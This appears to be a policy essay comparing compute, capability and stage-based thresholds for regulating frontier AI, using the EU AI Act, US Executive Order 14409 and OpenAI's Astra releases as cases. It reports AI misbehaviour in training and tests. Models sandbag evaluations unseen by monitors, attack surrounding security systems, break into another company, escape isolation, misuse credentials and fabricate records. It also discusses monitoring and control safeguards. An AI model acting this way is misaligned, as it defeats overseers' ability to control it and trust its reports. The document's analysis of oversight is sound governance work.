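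These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amending regulation in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

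### How well compute tracks risk

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the critique that defenders of thresholds most often answer. Hooker questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk, points out that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute, and expects any fixed threshold to become outdated quickly.

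Heim and Koessler concede much of the first point, calling compute a very crude proxy for risk. Three imperfect correlations link compute to risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors, so regularly that researchers call the relationship a scaling law. Lower loss usually goes with greater capability, but not smoothly. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Greater capability then tends to mean greater risk, depending on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

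Defenders of compute thresholds reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the threshold, which is to act as a filter. Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one. If the filter catches a harmless model, the provider has to file a notification and run some tests that it arguably should have run anyway, whereas a dangerous model that the filter misses may be released without anyone outside the company examining it. A filter that catches too many models is therefore tolerable, and the objection is strongest when Hooker can show that the filter misses dangerous ones.

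The evidence from 2024 suggests that compute thresholds missed little at the frontier. Transformer notes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, but also that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. Both can be true because a new capability may appear first in a very expensive model and then in cheap ones a year or two later. Compute is good for predicting that first appearance but poor for predicting the later spread to cheap models.

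Compute thresholds also work less well outside general-purpose models. The revoked US executive order had a separate 10^23 threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler doubted whether a compute threshold made sense for specialised tools, such as those that predict protein structure. There is little evidence for scaling laws in such tools, and data quality matters much more. They need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many laboratories.

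Caputo (2025) raises a different concern about the European threshold in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. In theory, the 10^25 line is only a presumption and capability is the real test. Caputo expects the line to matter much more in practice, because it gives officials with limited time a definite cutoff. If companies improve models by means other than larger pre-training runs, such as having them reason at length before answering, the cutoff could draw attention to the wrong models. The guidelines, published six months after his draft, partly deal with this by counting all training that improves the model, but they don't address computation at the time of use.

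### Four loopholes

Developers can raise a model's capabilities in ways that add little to its official compute total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four of these ways and proposes a fix for each. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, so the last column of the table shows how the European position has changed since.

| Technique | How it avoids the line | Proposed repair | Commission guidelines |
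| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains a model below the line, then improves it with a lot of extra training | Count it under the US order once it passes 15% of the original compute | The provider's own fine-tuning always counts |
| Model reuse, including distillation | A new model learns from an existing one | Assume a compute saving of up to about 10 times | The parent model's training doesn't count |
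| Model expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Assume a saving of 20–76% | The compute behind reused weights counts, with no allowance for the saving |
| Extra inference | The model computes for longer on each answer | Count inference compute too | Doesn't count, except to generate private training data |

The fix for fine-tuning is based on Pistillo and Villalobos's finding that fine-tuning improved performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original training compute. That gain is small, and the European rule has already closed the fine-tuning gap for original providers.

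Distillation is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on the outputs of a much larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos would multiply that total by up to ten to reflect what the student gained from its teacher, which gives as much as 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. Under the guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, unless those outputs are public, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher. The model therefore probably stays below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos had complained that the Act was unclear about reuse, and the Commission has now resolved the ambiguity in the way they warned against.

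One argument for the Commission's choice is that a tenfold multiplier would set the effective threshold for distilled models at 10^24 FLOP, or about $700,000 of chip time at the 2024 price. Many small companies distil models, and sparing small companies was one reason for using compute. The Commission can still designate a distilled model that turns out to be unusually capable.

The inference loophole is the hardest to close. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can match one trained with about 100 times more compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26, although each answer would be so expensive that this makes sense only for a few valuable tasks. They propose counting inference compute as well. But that amount depends on how people use the model after training, so a developer can't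 report it beforehand. A threshold that included it would lose the advantage of relying on a figure known in advance.

The multipliers for reuse and expansion have the same fault to a lesser degree. A regulator would need to know which techniques the developer used and how much compute each one saved, and Pistillo and Villalobos say their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure those savings. Applying the multipliers would make the compute count track capability better, but it would also make the count harder for outsiders to check.

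### A cost that developers want to cut

Dean Ball objects to the incentives that compute thresholds create. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares the thresholds with American banking law, which regulates banks differently according to how much capital they hold. That causes its own problems, but banks at least want to grow. AI companies already want to use less compute for the same result because compute is an expense, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

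Ball gives examples from both smaller and larger companies. About a year after the original GPT-4 came out, the AI company Cohere released a model that beat it with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. Sakana AI, a Japanese firm, merged existing open models into one that outperformed each of them, with hardly any new training. Large companies save millions of dollars from small efficiency gains, and what their engineers learn eventually spreads to everyone else.

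Developers can no longer avoid the European rule by merging models. Under the guidelines, a merger of two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers have also mostly not used efficiency gains to shrink their largest training runs. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to the end of 2023, while algorithms were also improving. A company that gets more out of each chip can train the same model for less money or a better model for the same money, and the leading companies have usually chosen the better model.

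This reply applies only to the leading companies. Trailing companies can use the same discoveries to build last year's best model cheaply, and they may never come near the threshold. Ball thinks regulators therefore have two bad options. If they raise the threshold along with the frontier, the law applies only to the largest firms, which in his view already take safety seriously, while everyone else soon reaches the same capabilities unobserved. If they leave the threshold unchanged, the law gradually covers much of the industry.

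Ball's alternative is closer to the defenders' position than the title of his essay suggests. He would drop compute as a trigger for regulating models but could accept reporting requirements for the very largest training runs, which would do most of what Heim and Koessler want from a first filter. They disagree about whether exceeding the threshold should also oblige a developer to test its model, since Ball prefers voluntary standards for testing. His confidence in the largest firms looks less justified after a year in which OpenAI itself has asked for limits on what developers may build.

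### How a fixed line ages

The ageing problem is easy to put into numbers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

years = log 10 ÷ log *r*

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a tenfold reduction takes about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold, the same reduction takes about 1.3 years. A developer could therefore reproduce a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024 with 10^25 FLOP by about August 2026 at the slower rate, or by autumn 2025 at the faster rate. After that, the compute needed would fall below the European threshold.

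The price of reaching a given capability falls faster than the amount of compute required, because chips also improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of AI computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At the slower rate of algorithmic progress, a capability that initially cost $70 million would, after 2.1 years, require compute costing $7 million at the original prices, or about $3.5 million with cheaper chips.

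The true rate is uncertain. Heim and Koessler found only a few papers that tried to measure it, with no agreement on which kind of performance to hold constant or whether to measure it before or after fine-tuning. Individual examples don't settle it either. Ball mentions claims that tricks such as Sophia, a pre-training method, could cut global compute use by as much as 10 per cent. His Cohere example involves an eighteenfold reduction in parameters, but training compute may have fallen by less, since the smaller model may have been trained on far more text. The rates of three and six are best treated as illustrations of how much depends on the true rate.

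Models can also improve after training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 1 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. They suggest regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold about a factor of ten lower than they otherwise would.

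Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. At fourfold growth a year, they become ten times larger in about 1.7 years, so a threshold set at the frontier soon has many ordinary models above it. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, one model available in the EU had officially been reported as above 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4. Pistillo and Villalobos, using a database kept by the research group Epoch, put the number at about 20 by the end of that December. They knew of none above 10^26, though that has probably changed if the largest runs have kept growing at a similar pace. In April 2026, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross the European threshold within months.

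A fixed threshold becomes both too strict and too lax over time, because it covers more and more models that are no longer close to the most advanced and misses small new models that have the capabilities that worried legislators.

### Moving the line

The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want the threshold raised to reduce the burden on local companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a change.

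Heim and Koessler thought the US government should consider updating its own threshold at least every couple of months. Even at the slower rate above, the compute needed for a given capability would have more than halved between the first of those European reports and April 2026.

Updating the threshold often is of little use if nobody agrees on which way to move it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since less compute now produces the same capability, but also a reason to raise it, since more small companies can afford a model that crosses it. The threshold should also go up if experience shows that models just above it are harmless. Cheaper hardware changes who can build a 10^25 FLOP model, but not what that model can do. Heim and Koessler suspect that the drafters of the AI Act confused the two when they listed hardware efficiency as a reason to update the threshold.

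A relative threshold would adjust automatically. For example, the law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. With fourfold growth a year, a record-breaking model would drop out after about 1.7 years. But unless the regulator collected developers' compute figures and published the record, a developer could not know in advance whether a planned run would be covered, because that would depend on what competitors had done in secret. A rule that covered only the top five models would have the same problem, and it would exempt the sixth however dangerous it was.

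The European system already has a relative element, because its real test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts that this standard rises over time. A provider whose model has just crossed 10^25 in late 2026 should therefore find the presumption much easier to rebut than it would have been in 2024. In effect, this updates the threshold slowly, case by case, but it requires a file and a Commission decision for each model. With tens of models on the way, raising the threshold would be less work for everyone involved.

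Raising the compute threshold is the right choice if the purpose is to catch new capabilities when they first appear, which compute thresholds do well. It would do nothing about a known dangerous capability that spreads to smaller models. To keep covering that capability, regulators would have to lower the threshold about tenfold every year or two, and it would soon cover more developers than any regulator has the staff to examine. For those smaller models, the only useful part of the European compute rules is designation, which depends on somebody having tested the model.

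## The case for capability thresholds

Tests can catch a dangerous model that a compute count misses. A distilled model like the one in the previous section can stay below the European compute threshold and still have learned much of its teacher's skill at breaking into computers. The harm would be the same whether that skill came from a huge pre-training run, another model, fine-tuning or longer reasoning on each answer, and a capability threshold covers the model in every case.

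Capability thresholds also stay useful for longer. If the compute needed to train a model that can write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) falls tenfold, a threshold defined by that skill covers the new, cheaper models as well as the old, expensive ones without an amendment. A very large model with no dangerous skills avoids the extra duties. Finding the models that qualify is hard because somebody has to test them, and there are more to test as models get cheaper to build.

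### What each threshold is for

Koessler and colleagues argue that compute, capability and risk thresholds can't replace one another, because each has its own job.

| Threshold | When a figure is available | Job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Before training, from the developer's plan | A first filter for models that need a closer look and some early precautions, such as better security |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | The main trigger for further safety measures, including a pause |
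| Risk | Only as a rough estimate | A guide to where the capability thresholds should be |

Capability is only a proxy for risk, though a closer one than compute. A model that helps chemists design medicines might also help terrorists design toxins, but only if some terrorists want to use it that way.

Ideally, a regulator would start from an acceptable level of risk and work backwards. It would set a limit, trace the paths by which a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the estimated risk passes the limit. Suppose it accepts an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. Suppose also that 20 groups try each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Then

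permitted increase per group = 0.0001 ÷ 20 = 0.000005

That increase is half of each group's original chance of success, so the capability threshold should be set where a model makes an attacker 50 per cent more likely to succeed. If only two groups were trying, the same limit would allow a model that made each group six times as likely to succeed.

These inputs are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because attackers may never get access to the model or defences may improve.

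Older industries often use two risk limits. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. AI companies also use more than one level, but they define each level by what their models can do.

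In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes capability thresholds as a compromise because they are more closely tied to danger than compute is and easier to measure than risk. By early 2025, they had become the most common kind of threshold in company safety frameworks. The Forum also wants companies to set thresholds before development begins, because safeguards against biological or cyber misuse can take a long time to build and a company without a threshold may end up deciding case by case.

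The Forum concedes that capability thresholds can miss how people will use a system after release. It describes an alternative from Meta, which starts with outcomes the company considers intolerable and the scenarios that could lead to them. Testers then ask whether the model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios, so a skill that attackers can already get elsewhere would matter less. The Forum does not specify how a company should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a decision OpenAI had to make in August 2026.

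### How Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two conditions, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- With no human help, it can find flaws that a system's makers don't know about (zero-days) and build working exploits for them. It must be able to do this for flaws of every severity, in many critical real-world systems with strong defences.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new way to attack a well-defended target and carry out the whole attack.

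OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. On 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI acted before it had proof. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. It also used isolated test environments, limited network access and strengthened protection for the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development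 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

On 1 September, OpenAI published its fuller evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra gained control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

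Experts then tried Astra against a browser and an operating system, both with strong defences. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when somebody opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI reported results for the version of Astra that it offers to approved defenders, which refuses fewer cyber requests than the standard version. This is sensible for a capability test because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and an attacker who stole the weights or bypassed the refusals could use that ability.

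Even with this evidence, the designation needed judgement. The first condition covers "many" well-defended critical systems, while the published examples come from one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to decide whether success on these would carry over to systems such as the control software of a power station. It was probably right to assume so, but another company could read the same definition and ask for evidence from ten more systems first. The decision was also internal, since under OpenAI's framework a group of its own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the process and recommends safeguards.

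At the Critical level, OpenAI must guard against criminals using the model to attack well-defended systems, and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The second danger exists before release, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development too.

OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days after the designation, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber skills. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters are supposed to catch the rest. OpenAI warned that its monitoring would sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

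Besides the delay caused by the capability threshold, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks that summer after agents in one of its tests broke into another company's systems. A model other than Astra carried out that attack, so a threshold that applied only to Astra would not have prevented it.

### What a clean result is worth

A working exploit is strong evidence that a model can write exploits. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, partly because of chance. Suppose testers give a model 20 independent attempts at an attack and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 attempts about one time in twenty. When a model fails every time, a handy approximation is

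highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of attempts

To show that the success rate is below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 failures in a row. Even 1 per cent may be too high, because at that rate an attacker who can run the model 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

Giving the model more attempts doesn't help if the test is poor, for example because the model had too little time or lacked a tool that a real attacker would have. A developer can allow for this by setting its warning level below the real threshold, though the size of that margin is mostly guesswork. A model that completes half the steps of an attack would, for instance, already get extra scrutiny.

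A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for signs of it in the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its notes, and less likely to include anything incriminating.

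OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally respects restrictions better than its predecessor. Sandbagging also can't explain why Astra did so well on the cyber tests. The worry is that a later model equally capable of concealment could appear safe on a test, for example in biology, by sandbagging. OpenAI says it needs ways to check a model's behaviour without relying on these notes.

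A model may also recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in real use. OpenAI set traps for its models by giving them very hard hacking tasks along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but this result alone can't rule out that it recognised the trap.

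This result is also a problem for capability thresholds because the model at the lower level behaved worse. Under a rule based only on skill, overseers would watch Astra more closely than GPT-5.6 Sol, although only GPT-5.6 Sol attacked its surroundings. Skill is still a good reason for scrutiny, because a skilled model can do more damage when it misbehaves. But overseers also need to test what a model tends to do and attach duties to the results.

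Benchmarks also stop being useful once a model scores 100 per cent, because they can't distinguish it from a stronger one. OpenAI's replacement test will probably be useful only until later models have trained on the flaws it contains. The company's thresholds similarly can't distinguish between the most capable models. Its framework has no level above Critical, so a successor to Astra that is twice as good at hacking would be at the same level.

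### Acting before the result is certain

Defenders of capability thresholds can answer much of this criticism by putting the burden of proof on developers. If a developer must act whenever it cannot rule out a capability, it no longer benefits from a weak test. In Astra's case, strict controls began 25 days before the formal designation. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, its staff could have spent those weeks working on a Critical-level model under the old rules.

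The drawback is more false alarms. If a developer must see a model fail 300 times in a row to rule out one kind of attack, it will struggle to rule out any kind for a strong model, so the strictest version of the rule would designate nearly every new frontier model. The rule would then work much like a stage-based trigger, and developers might reasonably ask why they should run the tests at all. One reason is that the results still show which safeguards a model needs. A model that is good at hacking and poor at biology needs different protections from one with the opposite strengths.

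A harder objection is that nobody can test a model before it exists. OpenAI ran its August evaluations when Astra was finished or nearly finished, and had done the earlier training under whatever security was in place at the time.

Developers could forecast the results instead, as the European rules already allow. They can test smaller or earlier models, see how scores rise with training, and estimate how the planned model will score. Such forecasts are unreliable because some abilities appear suddenly, but for a safety rule it is enough to know that a planned model might cross the threshold. A company whose last model reached High could assume that its next one will reach Critical, prepare the safeguards, and drop them if tests show otherwise.

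The forecast still comes from the developer, who has a reason to make it low. Koessler and colleagues raise this concern about risk estimates, but it also applies to test results. A company that could lose months of sales from a Critical designation has little reason to look for the one prompt that reveals the capability. OpenAI did look and published an unwelcome result, but a law would also have to work for companies that would rather not find out what their models can do.

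### A threshold the public cannot read

The US government has its own capability threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber skills. The agencies also had to decide how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

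The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", early users that the developer and the government choose together. Public release may come later. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the White House shortened this after industry objected.

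The threshold covers only cyber skills. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also rules out using this section to require licences for new models.

Some parts of the system are more voluntary than others. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objects that nobody volunteers to have a model labelled "covered". The NSA presumably still needs developers to hand over unreleased models. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger Zvi calls the system a licence in all but name, and expects every leading company to hand over its models because the consequences of refusing the government would be too severe.

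The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies had read the framework but most open-source developers had not. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

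The government had already intervened twice over the summer without published criteria. In June, officials became concerned that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and directed the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. Slaughter and May report that more than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and that the government lifted the restrictions four days later, except for Mythos users outside the United States.

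Concern about weak safeguards, as well as about the models' capabilities, prompted the suspension. Anthropic could not have predicted from a capability threshold alone that it was about to lose its customers, because it could have fixed the safeguards without changing the models' capabilities. A clear rule would have had to state how hard the safeguards must be to defeat and what Anthropic had to show to get its models back.

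The second case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company released to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that nobody had defined when the review period started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ended. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its own Critical level. The government may have had good reason to be more cautious than the company, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it applied a stricter standard or none.

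Secrecy stops developers from planning for a threshold, which removes one of its main benefits. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds from the previous section, makes this point in a comment that Zvi quotes. Most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the researchers who train a model may not know whether the order covers it. Ball also guesses that officials classified the process to hide that they couldn't agree on anything better than 10^26 FLOP. He offers no evidence for this, and the secrecy makes it hard to disprove.

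It may be reasonable to hide the tests, but that doesn't justify hiding the threshold. A developer that knows the exact tasks can train its model to pass or fail them, and a list of the NSA's hardest hacking problems would interest foreign governments. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI equivalent could list the skills that lead to a review, the evidence officials need and the possible outcomes, without revealing any test. She would also have the review end in release unless officials could name a legal power to stop it.

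De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run is over, whether a review will apply. A published capability threshold would only partly achieve this, because the developer still wouldn't know how the model will score. She therefore suggests adding a public screen, based on either capability or computing power, alongside the classified tests. If officials chose computing power, the screen would serve as the kind of first filter that Heim and Koessler propose.

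## The case for stage-based triggers

A developer can't know in advance how a model will score, but it knows when it will start a training run, let its staff use the model, or release it to the public. Under a stage-based trigger, a review is due at each of these steps, regardless of what anyone has measured by then.

The main reason to use stage-based triggers is that a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. Someone may connect it to the internet, give it a password or make it available to a million people. These changes don't add to its training compute, and they may not change its test scores either if the testers had already given it good tools.

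The number of uses matters a lot. Suppose a model does something seriously unauthorised once in every 100,000 tasks:

- In 3,000 test tasks, testers have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it happen even once.
- If staff give the model 50,000 tasks a day, it happens every other day on average.
- If the public gives it 50 million tasks a day, it happens about 500 times a day.

Any compute or capability threshold would put the same model in the same class in all three cases. Separate reviews before staff use and before public release require somebody to ask each time whether the evidence so far is good enough for the next jump in scale.

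*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds that some of the worst outcomes could happen before release. A thief could steal the weights of a model that only staff use, or a model could escape its developer's control during training. Because new abilities are hard to predict, it also makes sense to check models at fixed points in development, even if nobody expects to find anything.

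### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI runs its own stage gates, which it set out on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and it must pass a safety review before each move. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives much of the detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

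During research, OpenAI trains and tests its models in isolated environments. It doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Models at this stage haven't finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Researchers also use models on a larger scale than an ordinary customer would, in one case setting 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

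The first gate comes before staff can use the model for their everyday work. OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past jobs from Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. It also checks how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat in its working notes. Filters against cyber and biological misuse must be set up as they would be for the public. If the results are poor, OpenAI can keep the model in isolation. After passing this gate, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk.

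Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more tests of the same kind and uses an automated system to attack the model's safeguards. Outside groups test the most capable models. Reviewers also go back over the alerts the model set off during internal use, and this gives them evidence at the second gate that didn't exist at the first. OpenAI can refuse the release or limit the riskiest abilities to approved users, as it did with Astra's cyber skills.

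OpenAI decides at both gates, and nobody outside the company has a vote. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and a board committee oversees the process. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI's leadership approve or reject the group's recommendations about safeguards, so the executives who want to release a model also decide whether it is ready.

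### A safety case before more training

A long reinforcement learning run can make a model far more capable while it is still in the research stage. The safety documentation OpenAI proposed in its 28 September 2026 post would therefore add a gate during training.

The idea is older than OpenAI's post. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and its definition of development includes training and fine-tuning. A safety case starts with one main claim, for example that another month of this run will not cause serious harm outside the training environment. It then divides the claim into smaller ones:

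1. The training tasks do not reward the model for cheating.
2. The model cannot get out of its environment.
3. If it tried, the monitors would notice.
4. Staff could then stop it in time.

Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. If a test shows that the monitors miss one escape attempt in five, a reviewer knows which part of the argument has weakened and can ask whether the other parts are strong enough to compensate.

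OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of past incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of them. Developers should check training data for tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. The automatic graders that assign rewards should not see the model's working notes, or the model may learn to hide its intentions from the people who monitor those notes. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested and set a level at which it cannot proceed, so the gate includes a threshold. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so the two deployment reviews are still needed.

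Some of the evidence comes from the training run itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour during training, and uses this to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The company also gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to look for failures, and these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and making up records to replace lost ones.

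Ordinary tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. This is a good argument for a gate at every frontier run, since a developer can't simply reuse the previous model's safety case.

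OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In the meantime, the required documentation has to meet some lower standard. If nobody is prepared to stop a run because its documentation is weak, the gate only requires that paperwork be filed.

### What OpenAI has held back

OpenAI has stopped or delayed work at least four times since the summer of 2026, though only some of these cases resemble a gate.

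OpenAI's two-week training pause that summer covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security reports that in August the company also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. This hold is close to what a training gate should do, because OpenAI put off a specific step until it had more evidence. But it did so only after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the first warning about Astra, and without those two warnings the run might have started on schedule.

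The September pause was an emergency stop. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. In mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described training as having resumed only recently, so some of the work may have restarted after 1 October.

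The clearest example of a developer holding a model back at a gate came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done.

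This is probably the best evidence for stage gates so far. OpenAI had released the original Astra even though it was at the Critical level, so high capability did not rule out a release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, which the reviewers could consider because a release decision was due anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal.

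Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, or whether GPT-6.2 had to meet the same standard. OpenAI set the standard, judged the evidence and could have waived the result. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and citing 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's willingness to shelve a finished model is some evidence against that description of its culture, but it is only one case.

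A model refused at the release gate also stays inside the company. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some staff think certain new models may never reach the public, and one option under debate is to keep future frontier models in the laboratory. Such models would never reach a release gate. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk. The Hugging Face attack supports this, since the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

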